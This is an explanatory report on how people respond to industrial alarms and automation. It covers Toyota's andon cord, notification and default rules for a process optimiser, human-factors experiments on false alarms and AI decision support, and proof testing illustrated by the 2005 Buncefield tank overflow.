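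A worker who notices a fault, such as a seat belt that won't screw in properly, pulls a cord or presses a button. A numbered lamp lights up on a board and a tune plays, so the team leader knows which station needs help. The cars keep moving while the leader hurries over. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends.

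Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) gives timings from a handbook by Jeffrey Liker, who studies Toyota, and his co-author Meier. After a worker pulls the cord, the leader has about 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops. If the two of them correct the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving.

John Shook, who helped Toyota train American workers in the 1980s, describes the last step differently in *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. He writes that the line stops only after the team leader has decided to let it. This agrees with the booklet if a leader who doesn't pull the cord again has in effect decided to let the line stop. But if the leader never arrives, the line would stop under the booklet's rule, whereas a line that waited for a decision would carry the faulty car onwards.

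At the fixed position, workers are between jobs, so the stop doesn't cause new mistakes by interrupting them halfway through a task. Only one segment of the line stops. Small buffers of cars, worth at most about ten minutes of production, keep the neighbouring segments running for a while.

Toyota applies the same idea to machines and calls it jidoka, or "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an abnormality stops itself and lights the andon board. Toyota traces the principle to a power loom of 1896 that stopped when a thread broke, and says such machines no longer need a person to watch them. This is alert-only operation, but the machine stops before anyone is called. A slow response therefore reduces output but does not produce more defective parts. An optimiser, by contrast, usually keeps running while its alert is unanswered.

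### How often workers use the cord

Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week in 2007, according to the BBC's *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). The training company Gemba Academy gives a much higher figure, 5,000 pulls a day, which it attributes to the plant's virtual tour. Gemba Academy also reports an output of 2,000 vehicles a day, which would mean 2.5 pulls per vehicle. Assuming the same output and a five-day week, the BBC figure would mean about one pull for every five vehicles. The sources may have counted different things or covered different years.

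Neither source gives the number of pulls that stopped the line, and there seems to be no published measurement. Liker and Meier say that leaders resolve most problems before the line stops. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports the same impression from a visitor to a Toyota plant in Japan, that workers pulled the cords almost constantly but the line rarely stopped.

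A plant can handle 5,000 calls a day without overloading anyone, because many team leaders share them. The Japanese plant had one leader for every eight workers. If 250 leaders shared the calls equally, each would get 20 a day, and answering them would be a main part of the job. A control room operator may get fewer than 20 alerts in a quiet shift, but has to fit them around other work.

### Why some copies failed

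Schifferes reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord only twice a week, and attributed this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. So few pulls at a new plant almost certainly mean that problems went unreported, rather than that quality was excellent.

Liker gave the consultant Mark Graban a fuller explanation, which Graban later added to the Lean Blog article *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Ford had worked with former Toyota staff and created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Its finance staff then compared Dearborn with a plant that built similar trucks without these leaders, and threatened to cut the role unless there was proof of its value. Ford eventually dropped it. Liker believes the system would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it. His account doesn't establish whether the leaders were still in place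 when workers were pulling the cord twice a week.

General Motors had a working example in NUMMI, its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. Toyota's managers told GM that workers there would have an "obligation" to stop the line whenever they found a problem. Leaders promised to come within the job cycle of about a minute and were trained to look for causes instead of someone to blame. Shook reports that absenteeism fell from over 20% to 2% and that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year, with the same workers.

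These results can't show how much the cord contributed, because the whole management system changed at once. The workers had also lost their jobs when GM closed the old plant, and were glad to get them back. At GM's Van Nuys plant, which had not closed, the same system threatened a quarter of the jobs and weakened seniority rights. Many workers there resisted it, according to Lean Blog's *What GM Failed to Learn from NUMMI* (2015). In MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches*, Liker says a vice-president elsewhere in GM ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and copy it.

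Shook saw a different obstacle at a Detroit-area plant in 1995, where a worker fitted the wrong part and noticed only after the car had moved on. The nearest button was about 30 paces away and would have shut down the entire line at once, so he did nothing. People are more likely to report a doubtful case if the signal is close by and brings help before it causes a costly stop. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague before using the optimiser's off-switch, so a separate button to call for help might have been useful.

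The people who answer alerts also have to be available. In an anonymous review quoted in Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), an employee of the truck maker Hino wrote that team leaders were usually covering a workstation and couldn't step in to help. The review describes one plant in 2019, but the problem is easy to check for on a staff rota. Graban also describes a hospital that sent its "stop the line" safety calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

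### A notification rule for an optimiser

Toyota's rule must be adapted to work elsewhere. *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* (Manabe, Heller and Marinov, 2026) reports that even Toyota couldn't move its shop-floor practices unchanged into its own offices. For an optimiser, engineers have to replace the fixed position with deadlines based on how fast the process can go wrong.

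In the stirred vessel described earlier, an optimiser chooses the temperature. If the cooling pump stops, the alarm sounds at 75 °C, and the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute towards 90 °C, where the batch spoils. Someone needs seven minutes to start the standby pump, and the cooling water then takes three minutes to stop the rise. The control system can also close the reactant feed automatically. This stops the rise after four minutes, once the reactant already in the vessel has been used up, but it delays production.

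The engineers work backwards from minute 15, when the batch would spoil. To prevent that, the feed has to close by minute 11, and they set the deadline at minute 10 to leave a margin. Someone must start work by minute 3 to have the pump running by minute 10, which leaves three minutes to find a person.

| Part of the rule | Vessel's high-temperature alarm |
|---|---|
| First recipient | The operator named on the shift rota for this vessel |
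| Channel | Alarm screen and sound, plus the operator's radio |
| First acknowledgement deadline | Minute 2 |
| Second recipient | The named shift supervisor, by a separate phone system |
| Last acknowledgement deadline | Minute 3 |
| Automatic action | Close the reactant feed at minute 3 if nobody has acknowledged, or at minute 10 if cooling water is still not flowing |
| Condition for closing the alert | Cooling water is flowing and the temperature has stopped rising |

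The next table follows three possible responses.

| Minute | Temperature if still rising | Nobody answers | The supervisor answers | The operator acknowledges but does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 °C | Operator alerted | Operator alerted | Operator alerted |
| 1 | 76 °C | | | Operator acknowledges |
| 2 | 77 °C | Supervisor alerted | Supervisor alerted | |
| 3 | 78 °C | Feed closes | Supervisor has acknowledged and starts work | |
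| 10 | 85 °C | | Standby pump is running | No water is flowing, so the feed closes |
| Result | | Rise ends at 82 °C, minute 7 | Rise ends at 88 °C, minute 13 | Rise ends at 89 °C, minute 14 |

If nobody has acknowledged the alert by minute 3, making the control system wait longer has no benefit. Anyone who started after that could not get the pump running by minute 10, and the feed would have to close anyway.

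The last column shows why acknowledging an alert must not count as resolving it. The operator's acknowledgement stops the call to the supervisor, but the minute 10 deadline still applies. If the acknowledgement had also cancelled the automatic action, the batch would have spoiled at minute 15 and the interlock would have acted at minute 25. On Toyota's line, the leader's arrival doesn't cancel the stop either. Toyota says in its virtual factory tour that work does not resume until the problem is resolved.

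The control system should check the flow of cooling water rather than rely on a button press or the pump's reported status. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. The operator may close the feed early but should not be able to postpone the deadline, because there is only one minute to spare.

A second recipient helps less if the same event can keep both people from responding. If each person fails to respond one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. If half of each person's failures have a shared cause, such as a fire that occupies them both, both fail about one time in nineteen. The supervisor's phone should therefore not depend on the same network as the operator's radio, and the rule still needs an automatic action in case neither person responds.

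Some alarms, such as the high-level alarm on the tank in the worked example, leave no time to alert a second person if the first doesn't respond. But a process engineer may have a week to answer a notice, so the deadlines for notices can be set in days.

### Choosing the action when nobody answers

Closing the feed suits this vessel, but other processes and faults need a different default.

| Default | When it works | When it fails |
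|---|---|---|
| Stop | Equipment and product are safe at rest | Material keeps reacting, solidifies, or keeps arriving from upstream |
| Hold the last setting | The process is steady and help will come soon | Conditions change, or the last setting caused the problem |
| Return to fallback control | The optimiser is at fault and conventional control can cope | A sensor or pump has failed, or no automatic controller exists |
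| Continue in a narrower range | The optimiser works but has less margin or certainty than usual | Its software or data are faulty, or equipment has failed |

Holding the last setting gives people time, but how much depends on the next disturbance. Suppose the optimiser for the tank stops while 1.2 cubic metres a minute flow in and out, and the outlet valve stays where it is. If the inflow then rises to 1.5 and the outflow doesn't change, the level climbs by 0.3% a minute. From 60%, it reaches the alarm limit in 33 minutes and the interlock in 100 minutes. Holding would be reasonable during a short network failure, but not through a whole night with nobody at the controls.

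Fallback control is usually the better choice for this tank because its level controller can respond to the change in inflow. However, it can't be the default at Yokkaichi if the tower's valves still need a person whenever the optimiser is off.

A narrower range loses some of the optimiser's benefit but allows more time. If the tank's level were rising at its fastest, lowering the upper bound from 60% to 55% would extend the time to reach the interlock from 20 minutes to just over 23. The extra minutes are little help in an emergency, and the level also needs time to fall. Narrowing works better for slow problems. For example, if an engineer has not answered a notice about unfamiliar raw material within a day, the control system could restrict the optimiser to settings it has used often before.

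Stopping works well on an assembly line because a half-built car can be left unfinished for a while. The conveyor holds it in place, buffers protect neighbouring segments from the stoppage, and restarting mainly means coordinating the workers again.

A continuous chemical process doesn't pause when its equipment stops. If the control system cut all power around the vessel, the stirrer and any remaining cooling would stop while the reactant inside kept giving off heat. Liquid in a pipe may solidify as it cools, and a distillation tower that suddenly stops taking feed can leave the unit before it with nowhere to send its product. Restarting may take hours and moves the plant through temperatures and flows that its optimiser and fault detectors have rarely run under.

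Continuing can be just as dangerous. The Milford Haven explosion came after staff had kept the catalytic cracker running for hours. The default for such a unit has to be a planned sequence, which might cut the feed first, keep cooling and stirring on, and send the remaining material somewhere safe. Engineers need to work out the sequence for each unit and have the control system carry it out, because the default applies when no operator has responded.

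## Experiments on whether people act on alarms

An automatic default limits the damage when nobody answers an alarm, but it usually reduces production, so a plant also needs to know how often its operators will respond. An operator may not notice an alarm, may notice it but assume it is false, or may believe it and put it off because something else seems more urgent. Some operators respond promptly but do the wrong thing. These failures are hard to tell apart after an incident on a working site. In an experiment, researchers know when the fault began and which alarms were real, so they can measure each failure separately.

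### False alarms and the response to real ones

James Bliss and two colleagues studied disbelief of alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Students worked on a main task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if half the alarms were true, they answered roughly half. The others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

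Suppose a person who behaves like this hears 40 alarms, 10 of them real, and cannot tell which. They answer 10 alarms, so on average they catch 2.5 of the real ones and miss 7.5. Under the cost rule described earlier, they should usually answer all 40, because even a 1% or 2% chance that an alert is real can justify a response.

Learned fault detectors can be much less reliable than the alarms in this experiment. The detector in the earlier cost example gives three false alerts a day and there is one real fault a month, so only about one alert in 91 is real. An operator who answered that same share of alerts would answer about one a month, almost certainly a false one. Bliss and his colleagues did not test alarms this unreliable, so people may respond to them differently.

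False alarms can also change what people do when the system is silent. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, continuing other work when there is no alert. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed faults reduce only reliance. Thirty-two students did a tracking task and monitored a simulated system with an automatic aid to detect faults. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

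If an engineer lowers a detector's threshold to catch more faults, operators may therefore respond to fewer alerts and spend more time checking the readings themselves because they no longer trust the detector.

Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies the same year and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. This figure does not transfer directly to a plant, because faults there are so rare that a detector can be right in 99.9% of its decisions and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

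Professionals at work sometimes react to false alarms differently from students. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined air traffic control records in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System: Is There a "Cry Wolf" Effect?* (2009). The alerts warned controllers that two aircraft might pass too close to each other, and nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

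These controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge each alert for themselves. An operator who is called away from other work to deal with an optimiser has less information for judging the alert. Operators at the power plant in Shandong responded to none of the 244 alarms from one water heater. The effect of false alarms probably depends on how easily people can check them, which is a good reason to show a second measurement next to each alarm.

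### Long monitoring and taking over

A reliable alarm helps only if the operator can take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes taking over harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to the operator, who has to watch a system that rarely fails and then handle its most difficult failures. Even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Skills also decline without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

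Her paper drew on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) later tested part of the argument in a simulation where people monitored an automated task while doing others by hand. Participants detected far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability had been constant than when it had varied. A long record without problems can therefore make monitoring worse. Operators at Yokkaichi have gone more than four years without a reported problem with the model.

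In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The system's role ranged from none, through giving advice and acting with the participant's approval, to full automation. When the system failed, participants who had been using automation took longer to make decisions. They also had less situation awareness, the ability to know what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Participants who had kept some control over decisions lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to participants passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem.

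*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing the action. A fault detector that shows an operator which signals look wrong therefore carries less of this risk than an optimiser or a program that tells the operator which valve to move.

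In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether these results apply to complex work. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full control room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test for it. The disagreement matters for factories because most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simpler tasks.

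Some skills seem to last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, although they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A process operator may similarly remember how to move a valve but be slow to work out why the level is rising.

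Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The drop suggests that even experienced people can lose skill within months. However, the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of it.

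### The formaldehyde plant experiment

Most of these experiments did not involve process alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested people's responses on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants, in four groups of 21 to 23.

All the groups used the same simulator, but each had one more form of support than the group before. Group 1 had procedures on paper and alarms without priorities. Group 2 also had what the researchers called alarm rationalisation. Group 3 also had the procedures on screen, and group 4 also had AI decision support.

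*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Group 1 saw every alarm in white, while the other groups saw low-, medium- and high-priority alarms in yellow, orange and red respectively. The name "alarm rationalisation" is misleading here because it normally means a review of every alarm, whereas this experiment tested priority colours.

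Each participant dealt with three faults:

- **Failed pressure control.** The automatic control of pressure in the methanol tank stops working, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- **Failed nitrogen supply.** The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power so that the tank doesn't lose pressure in the meantime.
- **Failed cooling control, with an alarm flood.** Only a worker in the field can repair the fault, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test.

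The researchers calculated their measures from the simulator's records, and some of them have a different meaning in the alarm flood.

| Measure | The two nitrogen faults | The alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time from the fault until the participant switches the nitrogen valve to manual | Time until the participant switches the cooling water to manual |
| Response time | Time until the last adjustment of the valve, or until the switch to the backup | Time of the last action before the temperature spikes, up to 1,080 seconds |
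| Recovery time | Time until the low-pressure alarm clears | Not meaningful, because the participant cannot repair the fault |
| Error | Pressure has not begun to recover by the end, or the plant has shut down | The reactor reaches its very-high-temperature alarm |
| Consequence | Ranked from 1 (safe) through air in the tank and shutdown to 5 (implosion) | Ranked up to 5 (reactor overheated) |

### What the priority colours changed

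The colours made little difference in the easier scenarios. When the pressure control failed, group 2 had fewer alarms than group 1 and acknowledged more of them. When the nitrogen supply failed, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

In the alarm flood, group 2 made fewer errors (p = 0.034). The consequences also tended to be less serious, though this just missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Group 2 acknowledged and silenced more alarms, although both groups had about the same number. The colours may have helped participants choose which alarms to deal with first.

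Group 2 also had a longer "response time" in the flood (p = 0.002). This probably reflects better control, not a slower response, because Amazu and colleagues define response time as how long participants kept the temperature from spiking. A value of 900 seconds means that a participant kept the reactor under control for most of the test. Amazu and colleagues nevertheless describe the longer time as a drawback. Reaction time, which measures how soon participants began to act, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64).

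### What the AI support changed

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared participants in the same research programme with and without AI support. The support used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, to identify the fault and select the relevant steps of the procedure. A reinforcement learning program then suggested an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve, but the participant still had to make the change.

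For the two easier faults, Amazu and colleagues found that group 4 reacted and recovered faster than group 3 and had fewer alarms. When the nitrogen supply failed, the consequences were also less serious in group 4. Some of the extra speed was to be expected, because the AI could warn of a fault before the alarm sounded. The error rate did not improve for either fault, though almost everyone succeeded in the pressure-control scenario anyway.

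During the flood, the only significant difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms than group 3. Their error rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and the temperature seems to have spiked sooner for group 4 (p = 0.06).

With 21 people in each group, the experiment would miss a true difference of 30 percentage points about half the time, so AI support could still help during an alarm flood. But these results give a plant no reason to assume that support that works on one simple fault will also work during a major upset.

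The researchers also estimated the chance of success in each case using two statistical models: a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another, and a logistic regression, which adds up the effect of each variable.

| Fault | Model | Group 1: no colours | Group 2: colours | Group 3: on-screen procedures | Group 4: AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
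| | Regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Nitrogen supply | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| | Regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| | Regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The two models rank the groups differently for the alarm flood. The Bayesian network ranks group 2 first and the AI group third, while the regression ranks the AI group first. This is probably because the regression coded the groups as a single number from 1 to 4, treating each step as the same kind of change, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups. The Bayesian network could fit a rise followed by a fall, but it had data from only about 22 people per group. Neither ranking is strong enough evidence to decide what a plant should buy.

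Amazu and colleagues compared each group only with the one before it, so they did not directly test AI support against the plain alarm list of group 1.

### What predicted failure

The models also show which parts of the participants' behaviour were related to failure. The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of the test runs correctly and the regression 86%, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. The Bayesian network detected about 78% of the failures.

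The number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors in both models. In the regression, participants who opened more screens showing parts of the plant were less likely to fail. The number of acknowledgements slightly improved the Bayesian network but was not included in the final regression. Reaction time added nothing useful to either model.

A plant that records only how quickly operators acknowledge alarms or take their first action may learn little about whether they can bring the process back under control. It also needs to record whether they succeeded.

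The number of alarms is less useful as a warning than these results suggest. The researchers counted alarms over the whole run, including any that sounded after the participant had lost control. In the flood, the very-high-temperature alarm defined failure. A live warning system would have only the data up to that minute, so it would probably be less accurate.

When the researchers added questionnaires, higher workload and lower self-rated situation awareness also predicted failure, but training and familiarity did not. This is weak evidence about the value of experience, because most participants had very little.

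### Faster, but less aware

The paper by Abbas and colleagues covers 47 participants with on-screen procedures, about half of whom also had the AI support. Most of them seem to be the same people as in groups 3 and 4, so this is a second analysis, not an independent replication. With the AI, participants acted faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the consequences were nearly the same as without it.

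The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness. The abstract contradicts this comparison by listing increased situation awareness among the results. Lower awareness would agree with the findings of Endsley and Kiris, and with those of Onnasch and colleagues on automation that chooses the action. Eye-tracking showed that people with AI support looked mostly at the AI's suggestion and less at the procedure.

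The effect of AI support on overall performance is also uncertain. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the group without AI did better, but the published version reports the opposite. The researchers also averaged each person's results over all three faults, which could hide a benefit in the easy scenarios and a loss in the flood.

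Some participants followed the AI alone, some checked it against the procedure, and some ignored it. In a small selection of participants, Abbas and colleagues observed that people more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the procedures, while those with the least experience preferred the AI. If this holds more widely, the least experienced people are the most likely to follow bad advice from the AI, and they are also the least able to recognise it.

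The experiment could not show how much harm that would cause. The researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as the best possible ones, and none of the three scenarios was designed to test wrong advice, so an operator who followed every suggestion would appear to perform well. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to include some plausible but wrong suggestions and count how often participants reject them.

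An earlier trial of decision support gave a more favourable result. Hsieh and colleagues (2012), as described by Abbas and colleagues, gave 32 graduate students a system for identifying the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. The support may have worked better because choosing a procedure is a narrower task than keeping a reactor cool for 18 minutes.

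### How far the results can be trusted

Amazu and colleagues made 96 group comparisons in their main tables. If the support had no effect, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. There were 25, so the support clearly had some effect, although some individual results may be due to chance. A strict correction for 96 comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.0005. Eight results meet this threshold, and all of them concern the AI support in the easier scenarios, mostly its effect on speed.

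The reduction in errors with priority colours does not pass. In groups this small, a different outcome for one or two participants could also have raised its p-value above 0.05. The result is plausible because the colours help people choose between alarms, but another experiment needs to confirm it. The colours also cost little to add.

The accuracy measure is harder to use because the researchers replaced six missing values with zero. They calculated accuracy as a squared error, so a lower value should be better and zero would mean a perfect setting.

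Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, which also used students, explains that licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit because of their shifts and regular training. Students are suitable for comparing two displays, since both groups are equally inexperienced, but less suitable for estimating how often a real operator will fail. An experienced operator might have recognised the cooling fault at once, or might have relied on habits that don't fit this plant.

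The training took 30 to 45 minutes, and each test lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Amazu and colleagues gave everyone the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest. Participants had practised twice before the alarm flood but may also have been tired by then, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of practice and fatigue from the effect of the fault's difficulty.

The researchers also asked participants questions during the tests, usually at minutes 6, 8 and 12. For example, they asked which of two named alarms the participant should check first. This could direct the participant's attention to the right alarm, help that someone alone in a control room would not get. They asked the AI group different questions, about the AI's suggestions, so some of the differences between the groups may come from the questions.

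The biggest difference from alert-only operation is probably that participants expected a fault. They had come to the laboratory to deal with faults, and one began 60 seconds into each test, while they were sitting at the screens with no other job. The experiment therefore measured how well people handle an alarm when they are ready for one, not whether they would notice it after a quiet night or leave other work to answer it.

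### An operator who has not intervened for months

None of these experiments followed process operators through months of alert-only work. This gap is common in research on decision aids. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 (19%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

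They define separate effects for these changes:

- The **immediate effect** is the difference the algorithm makes the first time a person uses it.
- The **habituation effect** is the difference between using it for the first time and using it after long exposure.
- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost the algorithm after long use with people who never had it.

The formaldehyde experiment mostly measured something close to the immediate effect. The skilling effect matters more for an optimiser that returns control to operators after months. That effect could be harmful if operators have lost practice, or beneficial if they have learned from watching the optimiser.

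To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to several schedules. Some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. Their mathematics assumes that a person makes separate decisions with one recommendation each, and that the algorithm does not change during the trial. An optimiser that adjusts valves continuously does not fit these assumptions exactly, but a company could use similar schedules on a training simulator.

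Suppose operators who have never used an optimiser take 7 minutes to stop a rising tank level, and operators who lose one after using it for a year take 10. The skilling effect is then 3 extra minutes. For the tank in the worked example, the alarm limit would have to be lowered from 70% to about 65%, and the optimiser's upper bound would have to be lowered with it. No published experiment shows how large the effect is for process operators, or whether it exists.

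## Testing the whole chain from sensor to action, with the Buncefield fire as the case

Even a skilled and attentive operator cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds. In December 2005, no alarm sounded when a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The explosion that followed started the largest peacetime fire in Britain up to that time.

### How the tank overflowed without an alarm

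The official account is *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint body that regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the tank's level on a screen in the control room. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the tank went on filling.

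The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the gauge's reading, so none could sound however full the tank became. Control room supervisors normally waited for these alarms before acting, and nobody noticed the problem.

A separate high-level switch should have stopped the delivery. When the tank was nearly full, its floating lid was meant to lift a weight inside the switch, and the switch would then close the pipeline valves and sound another alarm. Technicians could test the switch by raising a lever, normally horizontal, to lift the weight. The lever could also go down, for tanks that needed a low-level alarm, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch.

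Only a padlock held the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain how important the padlock was. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, which installed the switch, seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After periodic tests, testers left the lever down or free to fall.

Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw it and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started a water pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably because of a spark from the pump. IChemE's *Buncefield incident summary* reports 43 minor injuries and about 2,000 people evacuated. Nobody died, probably because so few people were on the site early on a Sunday. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost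 £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes called Motherwell, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors recorded the fault inconsistently, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

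A supervisor who looked at the screen that night could still have missed the problem. The control room had no flow reading for this pipeline, so the supervisors could only estimate the flow from how fast the tank's level rose. A stuck gauge therefore looked much like a stopped delivery. The screen could also fully show only one tank at a time, and Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

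### The links between a rising level and a safe tank

An alarm prevents an accident only if every step from the sensor to the process works. The table lists the steps, what the Competent Authority found at Buncefield, and a test for each step.

| Link | At Buncefield | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The gauge stuck, and the switch's lever was not secured | Compare the gauge with a hand measurement; check that the float can still move the switch |
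| Logic | All control room staff could change the alarm settings, though this seems to have played no part | Simulate a reading above each limit; compare the settings with the approved record |
| Message delivery | No reported fault | Send a test message to the device the operator carries |
| Display | The tank's window was behind others | Check that the alarm is visible with the screen in its usual state |
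| Notice | Supervisors waited for alarms | Send an unannounced test alarm during ordinary work |
| Diagnosis | Supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank | Run a simulator drill without naming the fault |
| Action | The stop button on the screen had never been connected | Operate the real button or valve during a planned stop |
| Process response | The valves might have taken several minutes to close | Time how long the flow takes to stop |

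Some supervisors did not know that the stop button did nothing, and Motherwell never tested it. The quickest way to stop this pipeline from the control room was to telephone another terminal. A drill that ended when the supervisor pressed the button would have counted as a success even though the petrol kept flowing.

Plants often have to test the links separately, because filling a real tank past its alarm limit could create the hazard the alarm is meant to prevent. The separate tests should overlap so that no connection goes untested. At Buncefield, lifting the lever proved that the switch could set off the alarm, but not that the floating lid could still work the switch after the tester had gone.

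### Proof tests and hidden failures

Operators usually notice a broken control valve because the process changes, but a broken alarm can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Plants find such hidden failures with proof tests, which are periodic checks that a protective device or alarm still works.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and a proof test every T years finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It then rises almost steadily to about λT just before the next one. The average is therefore:

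average chance of failure ≈ λ × T / 2

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, treats the chance of an operator error as the human equivalent of this figure. The table combines the two for alarm equipment with 0.05 hidden failures a year and an operator who fails one time in ten, assuming that equipment and operator failures are independent.

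| Time between proof tests | Equipment has failed | Equipment or operator fails |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| One year | 2.5% | 12.25% |
| Five years | 12.5% | 21.25% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − equipment failure) × (1 − operator failure). With yearly tests, it is 1 − 0.975 × 0.9. If the plant tests only every five years, even a perfect operator would fail to prevent one accident in eight. Monthly tests help much less once the operator is more likely to fail than the equipment.

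HSE accepts the formula only for small values and for devices that the process needs no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. With tests every five years, the formula gives an average of 12.5%, but the exact average is 11.5%. Green (2016) warns in *Proof Testing* that a plant does not achieve the risk reduction assumed in the design if it misses the prescribed test dates.

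The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that real tests often miss some, because some parts cannot be tested during production or without destroying them, and some test methods are inadequate. Suppose a yearly test finds only 80% of the failures in the example, and the plant replaces the equipment after ten years. The detectable failures contribute 2% and the others 5%, so the average is 7% instead of 2.5%.

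Testing can also cause failures, as it did with the Buncefield lever. If one test in 50 leaves a device disabled until the next test, the device will be out of action about 2% of the time, however often the plant tests it. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* therefore advises plants to make sure overrides are back to normal after a test and to have a second person check.

The Buncefield gauge was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year, a thousand times the rate in the example. No test schedule could have made it reliable, so it needed repair or replacement.

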